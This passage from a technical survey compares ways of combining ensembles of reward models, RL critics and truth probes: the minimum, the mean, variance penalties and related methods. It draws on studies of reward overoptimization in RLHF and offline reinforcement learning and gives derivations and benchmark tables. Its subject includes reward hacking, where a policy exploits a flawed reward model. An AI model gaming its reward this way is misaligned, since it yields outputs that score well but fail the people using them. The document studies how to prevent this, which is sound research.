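A less extreme member can also cause problems. If one model's zero point is 100 points below the others', that model supplies the minimum every time, and training a policy on the ensemble is the same as training it on that model alone, with the usual overoptimization. Having one member that does not overestimate only prevents the score from being too high. This is a weaker guarantee than the claim by Coste and colleagues that policy optimization "will not result in overoptimization" under that condition.

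Good choices require something more, namely that every member gives a fairly high score to at least one good response. If $y^*$ is the best response, then

$$R^*(y^*) - R^*(\hat y) \;\le\; R^*(y^*) - m(y^*),$$

so the loss is at most the amount by which the harshest member underrates the best response. With the constant member, this can be the entire range of scores.

For truth probes, the condition is simpler. No probe can overrate a true statement, so the condition requires only that each false statement be scored below the cut-off by at least one candidate. If one candidate tracks truth everywhere, the condition holds, even if nobody knows which candidate it is. This is probably the best argument for using the minimum on probes. The further requirement concerns true statements, which pass only if every candidate scores them above the cut-off. A probe that always outputs 0 would fail any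 check that includes true statements, so it would never become a candidate. But a probe that gives high scores only to true statements like those in its training data would pass the checks, and the minimum would then reject every other kind of true statement.

### Pessimistic agents that can ask for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a more general result about an idealized agent. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history of actions, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

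1. Take the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. For each available policy, compute the expected reward under each of these models and keep the lowest value.
3. Find the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. Follow that policy, or let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent defers if a randomly sampled world-model suggests that the mentor would do better by some random margin, or if every policy's lowest value is zero.

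Suppose an event $E$, perhaps a catastrophe that nobody thought to describe, has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model and $\mu_E$ a model that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The two make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no evidence can favor $\mu$ over $\mu_E$ before then. With $\beta$ close enough to 1, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a lowest value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's initial probability, the agent avoids ever being the first to cause $E$ with probability at least

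$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

A guarantee can require extreme caution. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999.

For most events $\mu_E$ is false, since doing something new seldom ends all reward. The safety result therefore relies on a needlessly pessimistic member of the set, much like the one that ruined the minimum above. It does less harm here because it gives the lowest score only to actions that cause the new event, and because the agent can ask its mentor for help when every option scores zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. Both results assume that the true world-model is in the set and that real rewards always stay above some positive level.

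A developer with several truth probes could copy the last step by sending a question to a person when no answer's lowest probe score is above the cut-off. The agent's learning is harder to copy, because the agent sees what happens after each action and lowers the probability of models that predicted it badly, while a fixed set of probes improves only if someone later finds out which statements were true.

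### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues tested the minimum with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy and proxy reward models came from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies of one size, trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

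They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average for single proxies on clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher on noisy ones (the abstract says up to 70 percent). The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all produced these gains, so most of the improvement came from having five models. At large n on noisy labels, however, the mean overoptimized, while the minimum and the penalty did not.

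The differences in quality were modest for best-of-n and larger for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's on 57.8 percent of prompts for the mean, 58.3 percent for the minimum and 58.2 percent for the penalty. In reinforcement learning with the smallest proxies, the figures were 50.8, 57.9 and 59.0 percent. The standard deviation across the single proxies in that setting was just under four points, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that the mean did worse than the other two, and the gap between the minimum and the penalty is too small to tell them apart.

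For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm. Without a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score, and overoptimization did not return when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its gold score.

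The variance among the five members suggests why. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance rose almost threefold during training on clean labels. On noisy labels it started much higher and rose about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it rose only a little on clean labels and by about 20 percent on noisy ones. So a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that some members overrate, and the penalty mostly prevents this. Coste and colleagues did not report the same measurement for the minimum.

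Going from three members to four improved the results noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference. SAC-N, by contrast, needed up to 500 critics on some tasks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* finds that when the members' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on their mean approaches the best attainable one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members. Quadrupling the ensemble should then roughly halve the remaining loss. Members that differ only in their seeds may share much of their error, which would explain the early plateau, although noise in the results could also hide small gains.

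The appendix shows that the five proxies had slightly different losses on held-out data, but these did not predict which of them would overoptimize. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer who had kept only the proxy with the lowest validation loss could have picked one that overoptimized, which is a good reason to keep all the candidate probes.

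The experiment measured how highly the gold model rated the answers, not whether they were true. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single proxy wrote a long answer that kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained on the minimum answered more sensibly but put the airport about 43 miles away, when it is about 14 miles south of the city. The policy trained with the penalty put it about 70 miles east. Studies that trained reward models on human preference data have also had less favourable results with ensembles than this one.

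### One formula for the mean, the penalty and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one expression. For $k$ equally weighted members with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, it is

$$\tilde r \;=\; -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big) \;\approx\; \bar r - \frac{v}{2\beta},$$

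where $\bar r$ is the mean, $v$ the variance, and the approximation holds when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the rewards. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the expression becomes the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the largest exponential dominates the sum and the expression becomes the minimum. In between it is roughly the variance penalty, and the weight of 0.5 that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1.

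The formula also describes a penalized worst case. An opponent shifts weight among the members to lower the average, but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. With no penalty, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, while a very large $\beta$ keeps the weights nearly equal.

For the earlier probe scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the formula gives 0.60 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.31 when it is 0.1 and 0.21 when it is 0.01. A developer can therefore use a value between the mean of 0.65 and the minimum of 0.20. But choosing $\beta$ means deciding how much weight to give one probe that disagrees with the others, and the scores can't be used to decide that.

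### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five complete reward models take up a lot of memory. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the memory needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. The five ensemble members shared one frozen model, and training updated only 1 to 5 percent as many parameters as the full model has. Members built this way tend to be too alike, so Zhai and colleagues added a training term that pushes the members' matrices towards linear independence.

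On human preference data with a 7-billion-parameter model, the diverse ensemble predicted the preferred answer 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5 percent for a single fully trained model. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was still very large at 0.485, compared with 0.515 for the single model. The diversity term mattered more during optimization. Disagreement in the ordinary ensemble rose so steeply over the first 50 units of KL divergence that it barely distinguished good outputs from those of an overoptimized policy, while disagreement in the diverse ensemble rose gradually.

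Zhai and colleagues then trained a summarization policy on the mean of the diverse ensemble, and it still overoptimized. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean stopped this. The policy's proxy score fell while its gold score rose, as expected if the penalty removes false rewards. But they warn that the penalty can be too conservative with good outputs close to the training data.

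Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. A reward model's last step is linear: it multiplies the final-layer activations $e$ for a prompt and response by a weight vector $\hat\phi$. Their uncertainty estimate is

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_j e_j e_j^{\top},$$

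where the sum runs over the responses in the training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the confidence level. $U$ is small when the training data contain many responses with similar activations and large when they contain few. Under idealized assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward's error is at most $U$ plus a constant, with high probability.

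Suppose the correct weight vector could be any $\phi$ within a certain distance of $\hat\phi$, with $(\phi-\hat\phi)^{\top}M(\phi-\hat\phi) \le b^2$. The lowest score that any of these vectors gives the response is exactly $\hat\phi\cdot e - U$, so subtracting $U$ is the same as taking the minimum over infinitely many linear reward models. A linear truth probe has the same form before squashing, so a developer could compute this minimum from the training activations without fitting a second probe. But a few hundred labelled statements cover only a small share of the directions in activation space, so the penalty could be large for nearly every new statement.

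In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, $U$ rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. Disagreement within an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly the same size in total, did not rise consistently on the summarization data, and using five models did not help.

Zhang and colleagues also object to penalizing each response separately, because every response then gets the weight vector that is worst for it, although only one vector can be correct. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single vector that is worst for the policy as a whole. The penalty then depends on the average activations $\bar e$, and

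$$\sqrt{\bar e^{\top} M^{-1} \bar e} \;\le\; \text{the average of } \sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e},$$

because the length of an average vector is never more than the average length. This is much the same objection that Chenreddy and Delage raise against SAC-N. AdvPO also compares the policy's outputs with reference answers of decent quality, so that the policy gets credit for improving on them.

GPT-4 and human labellers judged the resulting policies on dialogue and summarization. In the table, "separate penalty" means subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each response's reward.

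| Comparison | Dialogue: win / lose (%) | Summaries: win / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalty from $U$ against plain PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Separate penalty from $U$ against one from three 3B models | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO against separate penalty from $U$ | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO against separate penalty from five LoRA models | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

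The last row shows that the reference answers made a very large difference by themselves on summaries. The table doesn't directly compare AdvPO without the reference answers to the separate penalty, so it doesn't show how much of AdvPO's advantage comes from being less pessimistic.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

Best-of-n is the setting closest to picking the answer that a truth probe scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how it fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the starting model, and let $C$ measure how rarely that model writes the kind of response a good policy would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss from best-of-n is at most

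$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term falls as more samples make a good response more likely. The second rises because best-of-$n$ can make a response up to $n$ times as probable, including a rare response that the reward model badly overrates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the second term reaches 1, the whole range, at 400 samples. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. Even with the best choice of $n$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical optimum is of order $\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, these are about 0.01 and 0.001.

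InferenceTimePessimism draws $n$ responses, computes a reward threshold from them and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the threshold. This limits how much the method can raise any response's probability, however many samples the developer draws. The method attains the optimal order when its caution setting suits the problem, and for any fixed setting its guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. It uses a single reward model and doesn't estimate disagreement.

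In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error is large on responses unlike those in its training set, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. They judge the chosen response by whether its final answer is correct, which doesn't require a gold model and is closer to what a truth probe should measure.

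In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model answered grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The error predictor had trained only on responses to grade-school problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best / 512 | MATH-500: best / 512 | BigBench-Hard: best / 512 |
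|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline at large n. On the two harder sets, developers would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the response with the highest reward among 1,000 set out its steps at length, got the wrong answer and ignored the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. The penalty detects unusual responses, whether or not they are false, so a common misconception in ordinary wording would probably get a low penalty.

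Accuracy depended heavily on what the small network predicted. On grade-school problems at n = 512, accuracy was 81.0 percent when it predicted the reward model's own features and at most 74.9 percent when it predicted the output of a random network. A more accurate predictor did no better, because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well and so failed to detect them.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic before any policy trains on it. PPO did much better with a KL penalty when it used the ordinary reward model, but better without one when it used the pessimistic model. This goes further than Coste and colleagues' result, since their ensembles still needed a small KL penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) penalizes disagreement among simulated human annotators as well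 as within an ensemble.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), training on fixed data with a stronger pull towards a reference model made reward hacking worse in later online training when the policy reached outputs unlike the training data, although the stronger pull is supposed to make that later training safer. The caution came from staying close to the reference model, while the ensemble of three reward models supplied the reward and a measure of uncertainty. The result therefore isn't direct evidence against the minimum, but it shows that caution at one stage of training can increase overoptimization at the next.

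## The case for averaging or a tunable penalty

Disagreement among ensemble members is evidence that some of their scores are wrong. Taking the minimum penalizes disagreement, but the number of members fixes the size of the penalty, and each result comes entirely from one member, which may be the faulty one. The alternatives are to average the scores or subtract a penalty with an adjustable weight. For reward models, the plain mean has ranked near the top in direct comparisons. Most of the detailed work on penalties comes from reinforcement learning.

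### When averaging loses nothing

Suppose $k$ members score an option whose true value is $\mu$, with independent normal errors whose standard deviation $s$ is the same for every option. How well a candidate value of $\mu$ fits the scores depends on the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\mu)^2 \;=\; k(\bar r-\mu)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Only the first term on the right contains $\mu$, and it depends on the scores only through their mean. Once the mean is known, the individual scores, including the lowest, give no further information about the true value.

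The minimum lowers every option's expected score by the same amount here, so it adds noise without favouring reliable options over unreliable ones. With five members, the variance of the mean is $0.20s^2$ and that of the minimum is $0.45s^2$. The minimum of five scores is about as precise as the average of two, and the minimum of ten is about as precise as the average of three. If one option is better than another by $s$, choosing by the mean of five members picks the better option about 94 percent of the time, and choosing by the minimum picks it about 86 percent of the time.

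With normal errors, then, the minimum can beat the mean only if the spread of the scores varies between options, as it does for critics between recorded and unrecorded actions. Even then, the mean and standard deviation contain all the information the scores give about an option. A penalty combines those two numbers with a weight the developer chooses, while the minimum combines them with a fixed average weight and adds noise.

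The assumption of normal errors matters, though. If every member overestimates, the lowest score is always the closest to the truth, and if the overestimates follow an exponential distribution, the minimum keeps all the information the scores hold about the true value. Truth probes don't fit either case well, because a probe can only overrate a false statement and only underrate a true one. The lowest score is therefore best for false statements and the highest is best for true ones, but nobody knows in advance whether a new statement is true.

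### One low score out of five

For example, five ensemble members might score two options. Option A gets a 6 from every member, while option B gets 10, 9, 8, 7 and 1. B's scores have a mean of 7 and differ from it by 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6. The squares of these differences average 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | B |
| Median | 6 | 8 | B |
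| Mean minus 0.25 standard deviations | 6 | 6.2 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 6 | 5.4 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 1 | A |

The penalized score of B falls to 6 when $7 - 3.16\lambda = 6$, so the preference switches at a weight of about 0.32. B's minimum is 6 points, or 1.9 standard deviations, below its mean. The expected gap for five normally distributed scores is 1.2 standard deviations, and B's is larger because one score lies far from the rest.

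As with the earlier probe scores, the numbers don't show whether the outlying member is broken or is the only one to detect a serious flaw. A penalty doesn't distinguish these cases any better than the minimum does, but it does depend on how much the members disagree. If the fifth member had instead given B a score of 5.9, the minimum would still reject B, even though four members rate it well above A and the fifth rates it only 0.1 below. A standard-deviation penalty would now accept B at any weight below 1.37.

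### Pessimism inside the training targets

SAC-N trains all its critics towards one target computed from the minimum of their estimates. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this is a mistake because sharing a pessimistic target can make the value estimates optimistic.

They analyse critics that evaluate a fixed policy and differ only in their random starting weights. The networks are infinitely wide, which makes their training simple enough to solve exactly. For the pessimistic rule they use the mean minus one standard deviation. Let $e_i$ be the part of critic $i$'s estimates that comes from its starting weights and that one round of fitting does not remove. It has one entry for each next state in the data, paired with the action the policy would take there. Let the matrix $C$ contain the influence of each training target on each of these estimates. Repeated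 bootstrapping then multiplies errors by

$$W = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \cdots$$

After many rounds, the two ways of training give the same estimate apart from the penalty that they subtract:

$$\text{separate targets: } \operatorname{sd}_i(W e_i) \qquad\qquad \text{shared target: } W \operatorname{sd}_i(e_i).$$

With separate targets, each critic's errors carry over into its own later estimates, and the algorithm measures the spread between critics at the end. A standard deviation is never negative, so the penalty can only lower the estimate. With a shared target, the algorithm measures the spread first and then passes the penalty back through $W$. Some entries of $W$ can be negative, since training a network to give one input a lower value may raise the value it gives another.

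For example, suppose one row of $W$ has the entries 1 and −0.8, and the corresponding standard deviations are 1 and 2. The shared penalty is $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, so subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.6. If the two errors are independent, the penalty with separate targets is $\sqrt{1^2+1.6^2}$, or about 1.9.

Ghasemipour and his co-authors checked how easily this happens by fitting linear critics to random data in 1,000 simulations, each with five episodes of five steps and 30-dimensional states and actions. They discarded the runs in which the estimates could grow without limit, and in 221 of the others the penalty turned into a bonus for at least some states and actions. Because the data were random noise, this doesn't show how often the problem arises in realistic tasks. The theorem doesn't directly cover the minimum, but the argument probably extends to it. The critics' errors in this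 setting are normal, and their expected minimum is again the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

Their own method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), applies pessimism only when it improves the policy:

1. Start $N$ critics from different random weights.
2. Train each critic towards its own target, $y_i = r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$, without reference to the others.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the mean of the critics' values minus $\lambda$ standard deviations, with $\lambda$ usually 4 or 8.
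4. If the data are narrow, also lower the critics' values for the policy's actions and raise them for recorded actions, as CQL does, with a second adjustable weight.

These penalties are far larger than any practical ensemble could produce by taking the minimum. By the formula of An and colleagues, an ensemble would need about 19,000 critics for its minimum to fall four standard deviations below the mean on average. In MSG, adding critics makes the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate but does not change the weight on it.

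The hardest tests were the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner. The reward is zero until the robot arrives, and the data consist of runs along arbitrary paths, so the algorithm has to combine parts of different runs.

| Task | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
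| antmaze-medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| antmaze-large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a pessimistic target, the method failed completely on these mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics and with both the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty. So the penalty isn't safer than the minimum if it enters the shared targets. The penalty was worse than the minimum on the easier Gym tasks, where four critics sharing a penalized target did less well than a single critic, while four sharing a minimum did about as well as MSG.

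Going from 4 to 64 critics made the shared minimum significantly worse on 7 of the 12 Gym datasets and left MSG's results about the same. This is hard to reconcile with SAC-N, which needed hundreds of critics to do well on hopper. The implementations differ in several ways, and neither group isolated the cause. One difference is that the version with the shared minimum could also include the CQL-style penalty, and An and colleagues had found that CQL itself got worse with more critics.

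Later work adopted the separate targets. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combined them with a weighted standard-deviation penalty and a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The method did much better on antmaze than earlier diffusion policies. ReBRAC-v2 also keeps pessimism out of the targets, but it selects actions using the minimum rather than a penalty.

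Truth probes have no shared training targets, so this failure doesn't count against taking the minimum of their scores. MSG's success is some evidence for a penalty, because its best penalty weights were well outside the range that taking the minimum can match.

### Members that share a network body

Sixty-four separate critics are slow to train. MSG ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs:

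- A multi-head ensemble uses one network with a separate final layer for each member.
- A multi-input, multi-output network takes several copies of the input at once and returns one prediction for each.
- A batch ensemble gives its members the same large weight matrices and lets each member rescale them with a few numbers of its own.

With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88 percent of the speed of a single critic. All three designs were competitive on the Gym tasks, where the batch ensemble did best. On antmaze, they failed for most settings of the two weights, whether they had 4 or 64 members.

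A set of linear probes on one layer closely resembles a multi-head ensemble, since every probe is a separate final layer on the same network. However, the shared body of a multi-head critic keeps changing during training, while training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. Some of the failures on antmaze may come from training the body and heads together. But if the body leaves out information that every member needs, neither taking the minimum nor penalizing disagreement will detect the problem.

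### Setting the weight by schedule

Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Offline RL (PBRL), from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses ten critics at most and two penalties with different weights. For recorded transitions, each critic trains towards its own next value minus a small multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation $U$:

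$$r + \gamma\big(Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big).$$

This was not enough to control the values of unrecorded actions, for which the critics have no target. So the method also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and trains each critic towards $Q_k - \beta_{\text{out}}\,U$. This lowers an action's value more when the critics disagree about it, so actions close to the data, where $U$ is small, keep most of their value.

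The best values of $\beta_{\text{in}}$ were between 0.0001 and 0.01. For $\beta_{\text{out}}$, starting with a large weight and gradually decreasing it worked on more tasks than any constant weight. Estimates of both value and uncertainty are poor early in training, so more caution helps then. Replacing the second target with zero, the most pessimistic choice considered, made the value estimates too low and the policy worse.

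PBRL averaged 74.4 over 15 Gym tasks, while the two best earlier methods in the comparison averaged 67.6 and 67.4. Adding a fixed random function to each critic, which keeps the members more diverse, raised PBRL's average to 76.7. On a walking task, Bai and colleagues found that $U$ was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger when they added a little noise to those actions, and much larger for random ones. But the policy step still maximizes the minimum over the critics, so these scores support adjustable penalties in training but don't show that a penalty beats the minimum at selection.

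For linear probes, the theory is more useful than the benchmark scores. In problems that are linear in known features, Bai and colleagues show that the standard deviation of such an ensemble estimates the penalty $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\phi$ contains the features of the new case and $\Lambda$ summarizes the features in the data. Jin and colleagues proved their guarantee with this penalty. But the result holds only if the ensemble's members vary as much as the data allow, and a few probes that passed the same checks may vary much less.

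### Learning the weight during training

Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) go further in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* and argue that no fixed weight can be right. They measured how far the critics' targets were from the actual returns in ten runs each of two simple variants of SAC. The error changed with the task, algorithm, stage of training and even the random seed.

Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), subtracts a multiple of the average gap between pairs of critics:

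$$\text{penalty} = \beta \times \text{average of } |Q_i - Q_j|.$$

With two critics and $\beta = 0.5$, the penalized score is exactly the minimum. Adding critics while keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 makes the penalty less noisy without changing its expected value, whereas the minimum would become more pessimistic. In the earlier example, the ten gaps between B's scores average 4, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 lowers B from 7 to 5. The preference switches to A at $\beta = 0.25$.

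GPL adjusts $\beta$ during training. It assumes that the critics' values for recorded actions are about right on average, because the policy did not choose those actions for their high estimates. It compares these values with the training targets, which use the policy's preferred actions. GPL raises $\beta$ when the targets are higher on average, since the penalty is then too small, and reduces it when they are lower.

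Cetin and Celiktutan tested this in online reinforcement learning. On a simulated humanoid, GPL reached a score of 5,000 about 2.5 times as fast as REDQ, a strong earlier method that takes the minimum of two critics drawn at random from a larger ensemble. On 12 control tasks where the agent sees only images, replacing the minimum in an existing algorithm with GPL raised the average score after 1.5 million frames from 545 to 620. Part of this gain probably comes from exploration, since an overly pessimistic agent avoids actions it would have learned from. Probes don't explore, so truth probes would not get that part of the gain.

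Adjusting $\beta$ also requires ongoing evidence about whether the current penalty is too large. GPL gets this evidence from the rewards in the recorded transitions. The nearest equivalent for probes is a set of labelled statements, but candidate probes disagree too little on those to show how large the penalty for disagreement should be.

### Calibrating disagreement on held-out data

A disagreement of 0.5 may be large on one task and negligible on another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) addresses this with split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set a margin for new cases. If the new cases come from the same distribution, a margin that covers 90 percent of the held-out errors should cover about 90 percent of the new ones.

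UNIQ builds on IQL and measures the gap between the two sides of the value recursion, $|r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)|$, on held-out transitions. It takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors and divides the ensemble's standard deviation by it. A ratio above 1 means the members' disagreement is larger than most of the held-out errors, and UNIQ then becomes more conservative in that state. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa$ standard deviations from the value in the training targets. Dividing by $\hat q$ makes disagreement comparable across tasks, but it gives no guarantee for any particular state because $\hat q$ is the same for all of them.

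On nine Gym tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 83.5 for SAC-N, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. Calibration did not remove the need to choose $\kappa$. Setting it to 1 gave a score of 77.4 on one walking dataset and only 13.7 on a hopper dataset, and Upadhyay chose a value for each task. But the same tests only weakly support tuning. Removing the penalty raised the two scores to 82.5 and 58.1, and over four tasks the tuned version averaged 59.4, compared with 57.7 without a penalty. These tests used a single random seed, and the full method scored 59.3 on the hopper dataset, compared with 101.6 in the main results, so even the larger differences are only a rough guide.

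A developer could calibrate probes in the same way, by comparing their disagreement with their errors on held-out labelled statements. The margin would hold for new statements like those, but not for unfamiliar kinds of statement, where candidate probes are most likely to disagree.

### Leaving out the most extreme members

Chenreddy and Delage proposed taking the worst case over sets of jointly plausible action values. They tested two such sets against SAC-N, which takes a separate minimum for each action. The first set contains only weighted averages of the critics' complete predictions. The second is an ellipsoid around the mean, sized to cover a chosen share of the critics.

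The worst case over the ellipsoid is the policy's mean value minus a multiple of its standard deviation across the ensemble. This is an uncertainty penalty, but the developer sets it by choosing what share of the members to cover instead of choosing a weight. For option B above, covering all five scores requires subtracting 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, which gives 1, the same as the minimum. Covering four of the five requires subtracting 0.95, which gives 4. This is less severe, but the low score still affects both the mean and the standard deviation.

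On RiverSwim, a small test problem, with only ten recorded transitions per state, SAC-N scored 47, the ellipsoid that covered every critic scored 55, and the one that covered 90 percent of them scored 60. Chenreddy and Delage think the improvement from 55 to 60 probably comes from filtering out extreme critics. On a simulated lunar lander with 1,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 69, the set of weighted averages 74, and the 90 percent ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98, 100 and 104. Relying on the most extreme critic therefore did the most harm when data were scarce, which is also when the case for caution is strongest.

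### Averaging weights instead of scores

Reward models can also be combined by averaging their weights. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the data order, training settings and starting checkpoint, then average them into a single model. This works only because the models share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough that the average is also a good model. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

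A policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time on summarization. Averaging more models, up to ten, improved results and delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging weights handles mislabelled data better than averaging scores. Each training run memorizes wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights weakens what the runs do not share, while averaging the scores keeps much of what each run memorized.

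For linear probes on the same layer this advantage disappears. If probe $i$ computes $\theta_i\cdot h + b_i$ before squashing, then

$$\bar\theta\cdot h + \bar b \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta_i\cdot h + b_i),$$

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the unsquashed scores. For probes on different layers it makes no sense, because their directions refer to different activations. Averaging the weights also discards the disagreement, so the developer can't use it to flag doubtful statements.

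### Requiring every score to be good

Adding raw rewards lets a very high score on one quality make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted responses that were both helpful and harmless, so they changed the scores before adding them:

$$u(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

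Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a response that is just good enough on quality $i$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater prefers the new response to that reference. If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given response, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability that the response is good on every quality.

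Suppose one response has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Their raw rewards both sum to about 4.4. The probabilities of beating the reference on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the first response. In experiments with a small model, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues did not compare the transformed sum with the minimum.

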